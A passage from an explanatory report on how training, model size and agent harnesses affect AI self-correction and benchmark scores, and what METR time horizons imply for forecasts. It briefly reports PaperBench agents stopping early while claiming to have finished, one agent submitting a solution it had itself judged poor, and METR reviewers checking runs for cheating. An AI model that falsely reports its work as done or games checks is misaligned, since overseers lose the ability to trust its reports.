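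Fine-tuning failed for two reasons. The examples contained errors the model made before training, and a trained model makes different ones. During training, the model got better at correcting the old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. The model also learned to write a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no changes, which Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse.

Reinforcement learning removes the first problem, because the model practices on answers it has just written, but it doesn't remove the second. The model can earn the reward for a right second answer either by correcting its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Both strategies can work equally well on the training problems, and with ordinary reinforcement learning the model learned to repeat its first answer.

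### How SCoRe trains correction

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore can't earn more just by improving its first answers, and has to learn to change them.
2. The model earns a reward for each right answer, plus a bonus or penalty when the second answer differs from the first in being right or wrong.

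If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer in stage two earns

*r*₂ + 10(*r*₂ − *r*₁).

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −10 |

A trivial edit to a right answer earns a reward of 1, while correcting a wrong answer earns 11. The bonus for corrections affects only how the model learns to write second answers, so training doesn't reward it for getting the first answer wrong on purpose.

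The next table compares the training methods on 500 MATH problems, with all figures in percentages. The correction and breakage rates come from the study's counts of changed answers, which it does not report for reinforcement learning on single answers.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Correction rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Own corrections, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
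| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

SCoRe turned a loss of 11.2 points into a gain of 4.4, mainly because the model stopped changing right answers to wrong ones. The model also corrected more of its wrong answers, rising from 23 of 237 before training to 29 of 200 after, but this increase could be due to chance.

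Both stages mattered. Without the first stage, the gain from revision fell to 2.2 points, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

Reinforcement learning on single answers reduced the accuracy lost from revising to 2.4 points, even though the model never practiced revision. If the model had still corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at its original rates, revising would have lowered its new starting accuracy by almost 15 points. Some of the improvement in newer models' self-correction could therefore be a side effect of training them to answer correctly.

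SCoRe's second answers were only 2.6 points more accurate than the first answers of the model trained on single answers. But combining revision with resampling worked better than resampling alone. With 32 answers per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while revising 16 answers once each and then voting raised it by 10.5.

On HumanEval, revising its own programs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score by 3.0 points before SCoRe training and by 12.2 points after it. Training on paired answers instead made the model almost as good at repairing another model's programs (59.8 percent, versus 60.6 percent with SCoRe), but revising its own programs then lowered its score by 1.8 points. A model's skill at fixing planted errors or another model's errors can therefore be a poor guide to how well it corrects its own.

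Kumar and colleagues also tried a version of SCoRe on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. After training, revision raised its accuracy on MATH from 23.0 to only 24.0 percent. Small models may benefit less, but the models being compared came from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### How rewarding final answers produced checking

SCoRe trains a model to make a separate second attempt, whereas reasoning models can check their work and change their approach before giving their first answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek produced this behavior without rewarding it directly.

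Training began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model, and used problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. It received rewards only for correct final answers and for putting its thinking and answer in the required format.

The training method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. If *r* is an answer's reward, its score is

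(*r* − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all use the correct format, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the whole text of the high-scoring answers more likely, including any checks they contain. If answers with checks are right more often, the model learns to check more.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using "wait" much more often. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

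The model's size never changed, so it can't explain the improvement. The effects of training and thinking are harder to separate, because training also taught the model to think for longer. When the researchers doubled the maximum length of its answers late in training, both accuracy and answer length jumped. AIME accuracy also doesn't show how many errors the model corrected rather than avoided.

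Reinforcement learning probably strengthened a habit of checking that the pretrained model already had. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that this model had seen a large amount of reasoning text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the pretrained model 500 math problems and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's check". R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning, reflected more often, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

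Longer answers aren't proof of better checking either. The GRPO formula divides by the length of each answer, so each token in a 2,000-token wrong answer receives half the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token one. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this encourages long wrong answers. Removing the bias stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and did not reduce the model's performance.

### Why the same training helps some models more

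If reinforcement learning strengthens a model's existing habits, its effect should depend on what those habits are. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B received the same reinforcement learning. The models have about the same number of parameters and started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama only about 30. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its work and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama.

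The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained these habits before giving it the same reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong but still contained checking and backtracking. When the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent, so longer text alone was not enough.

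Changing the pretraining data had a similar effect. The researchers pretrained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, rewritten from documents rich in these habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen. The same amount of mathematical text with few of these habits helped little.

This is strong evidence that training data affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, because the researchers changed the data while keeping the model's size fixed. Size seems to matter less for these habits. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than Llama-3.2-3B, but it still rarely backtracked and showed every habit less often than Qwen-2.5-3B.

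The experiments used small models and one game, in which backtracking often means trying another combination rather than correcting a mistake. Late in training, Qwen made fewer explicit checks and began trying one combination after another without comment. Counting words such as "wait" can therefore miss some of a model's checking.

A small model can also learn from a larger one's reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts a DeepSeek experiment with two 32-billion-parameter models. The model trained on examples written by DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, while the one trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0 percent. Training can therefore produce a gap of more than 25 points between models of the same size, although this experiment measured accuracy rather than self-correction.

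### What second thoughts do to answers

When reasoning models reconsider an answer, they usually keep it. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the thinking of eight models on math problems and compared the candidate answers before and after each reflection. More than 90 percent of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where they had less to correct.

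These figures are shares of all reflections, so they don't mean that models correct fewer than 2 percent of their errors. If a model already has the right answer before 90 percent of its reflections, at most 10 percent of them can correct a wrong answer. The method also starts counting at the first candidate answer, so it misses errors that a model fixes before that. Reflection can matter more when there is a known error to fix, as the experiments with planted errors and the word "Wait" show.

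Longer thinking can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to find out when this happens. In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits it has. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent. The model often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distraction.

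The effect of longer thinking depended on the model and the task. When the distractions were computer code, longer thinking lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy to about 80 percent but raised that of OpenAI's o3. On standard arithmetic problems, models stayed highly accurate as they thought for longer. When models predicted students' grades from their habits, longer thinking led some to rely less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the models a few examples of students with their actual grades largely fixed this.

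On logic puzzles about who lives where, the researchers compared five answers to each puzzle and found that the longest were usually the least accurate. In those, the models tested too many possibilities and kept doubting correct deductions. But a model may think for longer because an attempt is already going badly, so the extra thinking may not have caused the errors. When the researchers set the amount of thinking themselves, the results on these puzzles were much less consistent. The fruit-counting result is stronger evidence that extra thinking does harm, because Claude Opus 4 got worse with more thinking in both kinds of test.

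Gema and colleagues chose tasks likely to expose this problem, so their results don't show how common it is. They also measured final accuracy rather than corrections. On the running-sum task described earlier, thinking kept models from being influenced by their own past errors.

Training can change whether longer thinking helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound. Longer thinking sharply reduced the accuracy of an untrained model and gave no clear benefit after ordinary reinforcement learning. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, longer thinking helped, but only up to about 35 to 40 tokens, where accuracy peaked at 77.1 percent.

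### Changing size and training separately

Recent experiments with agents have varied model size while keeping the training data or method fixed. *OS-Wizard* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on the same examples of using specialized software. Success rose 6.5 points as the model grew from 4 to 9 billion parameters, and another 13.8 points from 9 to 27 billion. In *RetroAgent* (2026), which trains agents to learn from reviews of their past attempts, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised success at online shopping by only 1.3 to 1.6 points.

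The benefits of size and training also depend on each other. Before the OS-Wizard training, the larger models were not consistently better than the smaller ones. With more training examples, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models kept improving, while the smallest largely stopped. A larger model may therefore outperform a smaller one only after suitable training.

The same seems true of training that relies on a model's judgment of its own work. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a method in which a model learns by looking back at its own attempts. The method clearly outperformed GRPO on larger Qwen3 models but only slightly on smaller ones, and it did worse on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), models used checks of their own answers as a training signal. Accuracy on a single attempt improved at every size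 tested. With several attempts, the gains were larger at 4 and 8 billion parameters and mixed at 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

These experiments measure task success, so they can't show whether larger models corrected more errors or made fewer. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested more directly whether agents use what they learn from experience. Six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters wrote short lessons from past attempts and read them before new tasks. Larger models succeeded more often, but at every size, altering the lessons had little effect on the models' behavior, so an agent can write a sensible lesson about its mistakes and then make little use of it. Altering the full records of past attempts had a much larger effect.

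Comparisons between releases, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4 with o1, can't separate the effects of size, training and thinking. Better training is the most likely main reason for the newer models' gains, since it has improved self-correction in models of fixed size. Its share of the gains is unknown, and the training may have been more effective because the models were larger.

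## How much the surrounding software adds

Changing the harness can shift an agent's score by tens of percentage points without changing the model. This effect doesn't reliably shrink as models improve. It is largest when the old harness left out information the model needed, such as the model's own earlier reasoning. On coding tasks, elaborate harnesses have added little to a simple loop.

### One change with opposite effects

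In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. A language model graded each attempt against a detailed list of requirements. In the basic harness, agents had up to 12 hours but could stop sooner. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then tested three models in a second harness, which removed the option to stop early and prompted agents to work in small steps. The table shows average scores in percent.

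| Model | Free to stop | Made to continue |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first harness and o1 in the second. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have stayed ahead if they had removed the option to stop without changing the prompts. They made both changes at once, so they can't confirm this from the results.

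All three models are now obsolete, but the example shows why it helps to ask what exactly a harness supplies. It may supply any of these:

- feedback, such as the output of a test or a command
- memory of what the agent has done and thought
- a clean history, without the agent's old errors
- extra attempts, with some way to choose among them
- a decision about when to stop

In PaperBench's second harness, the model could not decide when to stop. That could help models that stopped too early, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom did, so it had less to gain.

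### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the agent's number, squared and capped at 100 percent. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores 25 percent on that level.

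In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI traced much of the problem to the official harness's handling of memory in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private thinking after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a version that kept the thinking and summarized long histories instead of cutting them. On the benchmark's public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

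ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Its "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's thinking between requests and summarizes long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the model's scores and total costs at six levels of thinking.

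| Thinking | Standard score (%) | Standard cost | Adapter score (%) | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every level of thinking, so a larger budget can't explain the gain. From the low setting upward, more thinking steadily raised the score on the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. On the standard harness, the model may have used the extra thinking to reconstruct earlier thinking that the harness had not retained. Retaining thinking probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the adapter added 61.5 points even with no thinking. Better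 handling of long histories may account for much of the gain there.

On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, a gain of 55 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on a different harness, and comparing that with Sol's 7.8 percent would credit the new model with 92 points, although 37 of them came only with the change of harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI relied on the 99.9 percent score when it launched GPT-6 Astra. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard harness and 100 percent with the adapter, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

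A harness can also contain its designer's knowledge of a particular task. The Decoder describes a test in which a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1 percent on a known game but left it at zero on an unfamiliar one. The adapter's gains are more informative about models in general, because the adapter stores and summarizes text the same way for every game.

### Simple loops and commercial agents

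METR measures time horizons with two general-purpose harnesses. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe calls the model several times before each action. One call suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others compare the proposals so that only the best one runs. METR (2026) compared these harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models.

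Neither commercial agent clearly did better than the software METR compared it with, which was ReAct for Claude Code and Triframe for Codex. METR resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, which is almost a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, so Triframe may have been slightly better.

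Some of the failures involved features meant to help. Claude Code prompts the model to keep to-do lists on long tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it instead of trying another approach. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. People usually check on these products during use, so the products may do better in ordinary use than in METR's fully automated tests.

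The choice of harness may affect token use in coding more than the success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times between harnesses, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. Adding components to a harness doesn't always improve results. ARC Prize reports that one winning entry in its ARC-AGI-3 contest for outside developers got its top score with all the extra components switched off.

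### Teams of agents

Some harnesses divide a task among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Depending on the design, the agents in a team worked independently, reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or had a coordinator and also talked to one another directly. All five designs had the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. The table shows the average success rates, in percent, of the single agent and the best team design on each benchmark.

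| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 |

Teams helped most when the work split easily into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents and used much of its budget on messages between them. Independent agents did worst on PlanCraft,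 at 17.0 percent.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This threshold is at best a rough guide. Teams of agents gained a little on WorkBench, even though the single agent was well above the threshold there, and gained almost nothing on two of the three benchmarks where it was below. Their statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results that were not used to fit it, although it correctly predicted the best design in 87 percent of cases.

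The threshold also doesn't show that stronger models need teams less. A single agent's success rate depends on both the task's difficulty and the model's strength, and a high rate leaves less room for improvement. The researchers deliberately left out of the statistical model a term for whether coordination overhead affects stronger models differently.

One measure of error amplification estimates the extra computation caused by failures of coordination. It was 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checks the others' work. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

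### The same questions in three harnesses

Harnesses made a larger difference on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Jason Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses. The first was ReAct, the second had the model act in turn as a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan before it could use any tools, then carry out the plan. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points.

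| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The Claude models followed this pattern on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest of them, had the largest gap, answering 56 percent correctly in ReAct and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater.

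These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault that occurred only with Claude models. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gaps on harder questions fell to 20 points for Haiku, 10 for Sonnet and 14 for Opus.

The comparison with ReAct also mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, because ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor. The other two harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them gives better evidence about loop design. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0 percent when it planned first and 75.2 percent with the three roles. Thinking was off for all models, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable than usual.

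Starace also found that, on the harder questions, agents recovered from a tool error an average of 38 percent of the time in ReAct, 51 percent with a plan written first and 57 percent with the three roles. But Starace counted any run that hit an error and still ended with the right answer as a recovery, so a harness that improved accuracy for other reasons, such as a better search tool, would also raise this rate.

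These results show that a comparison of models can easily become a comparison of harnesses. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5 scored 82.2 percent when it planned first, 26 points more than Opus scored in ReAct. But in its best harness, Opus scored slightly above 82.2 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, such as 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 2.82 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5, without naming the harness beside it. A reader can't tell from those two scores how much of the difference comes from the models.

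### What a larger budget adds

A score also depends on how many attempts, tokens or hours the agent gets. If the harness can recognize a success, a second independent attempt raises a success rate of *p* by

*p*(1 − *p*).

The second attempt adds 9 points for a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time, 25 points at 50 percent and 9 points at 90 percent. Measured in points, extra attempts help a middling model most. But the second attempt removes a share of the remaining failures equal to the model's success rate, so by that measure the strongest model gains most. Arimbur's fresh attempts at HumanEval fit this pattern, since they removed a larger share of failures for the larger Llama than for the smaller one.

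Giving a single run more time may add much less. Extending PaperBench's time limit from 12 to 36 hours raised o1's score only from 24.4 to 26.0 percent. On a subset of papers, its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and people with graduate training in machine learning overtook it after 24 hours. The agent quickly wrote a lot of code but failed to work out how to improve it.

METR found a similar limit with a newer model. When it raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the estimated time horizon barely changed. Neither test compared weaker and stronger models at several budgets, so neither shows whether stronger models make better use of long runs.

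A better harness can also raise a model's success rate and lower costs without allowing more model calls. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve test in which OpenAI's Astra had to stand three bottles upright using robotic arms. New control software let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With the same limit on model calls, successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

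### Do stronger models need less help?

There is good evidence that models take over some of a harness's work as they improve. In March 2026, every leading model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 percent without the adapter. It kept precise notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote planners and search programs for each game, which a developer would otherwise have had to build into the harness. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize expects this to continue, because step-by-step reasoning also began as a prompting technique and later became part of the models.

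Stronger models may also benefit more from a harness. Memory helps more when the model's earlier conclusions were right, and a failed test helps more when the model can find the cause. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol made better use of official tests than a much weaker Qwen model did. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 36 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum thinking, though the two were tested on different sets of games.

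But the strongest model does not always gain the most. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reached 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16 percent in ARC Prize's results. GPT-6 Astra gained less, partly because it started too high to gain as much.

Both arguments can be right because they apply to different parts of the harness. A model can learn to plan, take notes, check its work and decide when to stop, so instructions for doing these things should become less valuable. But it can't produce the result of a test that nobody has run, or use its earlier reasoning if the harness discards it between calls. The harness will still have to supply feedback and storage, however strong the model becomes.

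## What the evidence implies for forecasts

Forecasts of AI agents' progress often extend the trend in METR's time horizons, which have grown exponentially since 2019. Extending the trend is reasonable for software tasks whose results a program can check. It is riskier for other work, because the tasks that agents complete reliably in real research are much shorter than the trend suggests. The horizons also don't show how much of the growth came from making fewer errors and how much from recovering from them, and the two may not carry over equally well to real work.

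### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of its paper on long software tasks. METR now describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of its own quality testers.
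2. An agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

*S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*T*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *T* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *T* is two hours and *β* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. With a *β* of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is only about a tenth of the 50 percent horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6.

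A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. A set of 1,000 one-hour math problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that can't correct itself should do badly on such a task, but METR's estimates don't measure self-correction separately, because they use only whether each run succeeded.

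The human times also need careful interpretation. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

### The trend and its revisions

METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed the horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and estimated the trend again. The table gives the doubling times in days, with the last column calculated from the revised figures.

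| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

The choice of starting year for the trend affects the forecast more than the revision does. Projecting one year ahead from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 gives about 43 hours with the trend since 2019 and about 210 hours with the trend since 2024. The faster trend is based on fewer models and a shorter period.

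The revision shows how much the trend depends on the tasks. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Higher estimates for newer models and lower ones for older models made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The change for GPT-5 alone equals almost three months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

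METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the time horizons of the strongest models will be off in the same direction.

By early 2026, the leading models were solving so many of the tasks that METR could no longer measure their capabilities precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those bounds are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

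This uncertainty doesn't justify assuming slow progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the leading model cited in her forecast. By March she considered her prediction much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

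On November 20, 2026, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment than at coding.

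In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A single trend line can't describe both kinds of task well.

### What a forecast has to assume

Someone who extends the trend to predict when agents will take over long projects relies on four premises:

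- Agents will keep making fewer errors per step.
- Agents will keep recovering from a larger share of their errors.
- The tasks in the tests resemble real work.
- The sources of past progress will continue.

In a forecast, a lower error rate can partly substitute for better recovery, and vice versa. In the simple recovery formula for long tasks, halving the number of unrecovered errors doubles the length of task an agent can complete. An agent can do this by making half as many errors, or by recovering from 95 percent of them instead of 90 percent. When recovery is weaker, the same five-point gain has much less effect. Going from 50 to 55 percent increases that length by only 11 percent.

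Suppose an agent makes 20 errors per 1,000 steps and recovers from half of them. It then has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. A year of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time would raise this to about 480 steps. The table shows three ways to reach 480 steps. Its last column shows what would happen if each improved agent then got poorer feedback and recovered from only half of its errors.

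| Source of progress | Errors per 1,000 steps | Errors recovered | Steps at 50% success | Steps with poorer feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | 2.9 | 50% | 480 | 480 |
| Better recovery | 20 | 93% | 480 | 69 |
| Both equally | 7.6 | 81% | 480 | 180 |

All three agents would have the same time horizon in a test, and a forecaster could not tell them apart from METR's success rates. But in real work with poor feedback, one of them could complete tasks seven times as long as another. The numbers are only an illustration, but a gap like this is why a forecaster would want to know how an agent improved.

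The records of agent runs described earlier allow a rough check of the formula. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many unrecovered errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the formula would predict a horizon about three times as long. On its original tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one version of its testing software, a 2.2-fold increase, and 59 and 164 minutes in another, a 2.8-fold increase. The agreement may be partly luck, because METR's tasks were different and its estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

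The experiments described earlier support the premise about fewer errors more strongly than the premise about recovery. The evidence on recovery is less consistent and comes mostly from comparisons between model generations.

Recovery may also have a ceiling. If a tenth of an agent's errors give no sign that anything is wrong and the agent never finds them, it can recover from at most 90 percent of its errors. It can then complete tasks at most ten times as long as it could without recovery. Growth beyond that would have to come from fewer errors or better feedback. A forecast can therefore still hold if recovery stalls, but only if errors keep falling fast enough to make up for it.

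### Whether the tests resemble real work

METR warns against treating its tasks as typical jobs. The tasks mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check. Real work often depends on other people, earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

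The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the horizons because of these problems. Besides the automatic scoring, he cites METR's acknowledgment that none of the tasks involve other agents and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small, unrepresentative group.

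The objection about punishing mistakes implies that agents could recover from errors less often in real work than in tests, even if they were just as good at noticing them. An agent that breaks its program in a test can usually undo the change and try again. If it sends a wrong invoice to a customer or deletes the only copy of a file, noticing the error a minute later may not help.

Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because even a poor measure of real work can track progress if scores rise along with the ability to do that work. METR found similar exponential trends in other subjects, though with very different horizons. Data from actual workplaces are needed to tell whether this also holds for work that no program can score.

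### Results from real research

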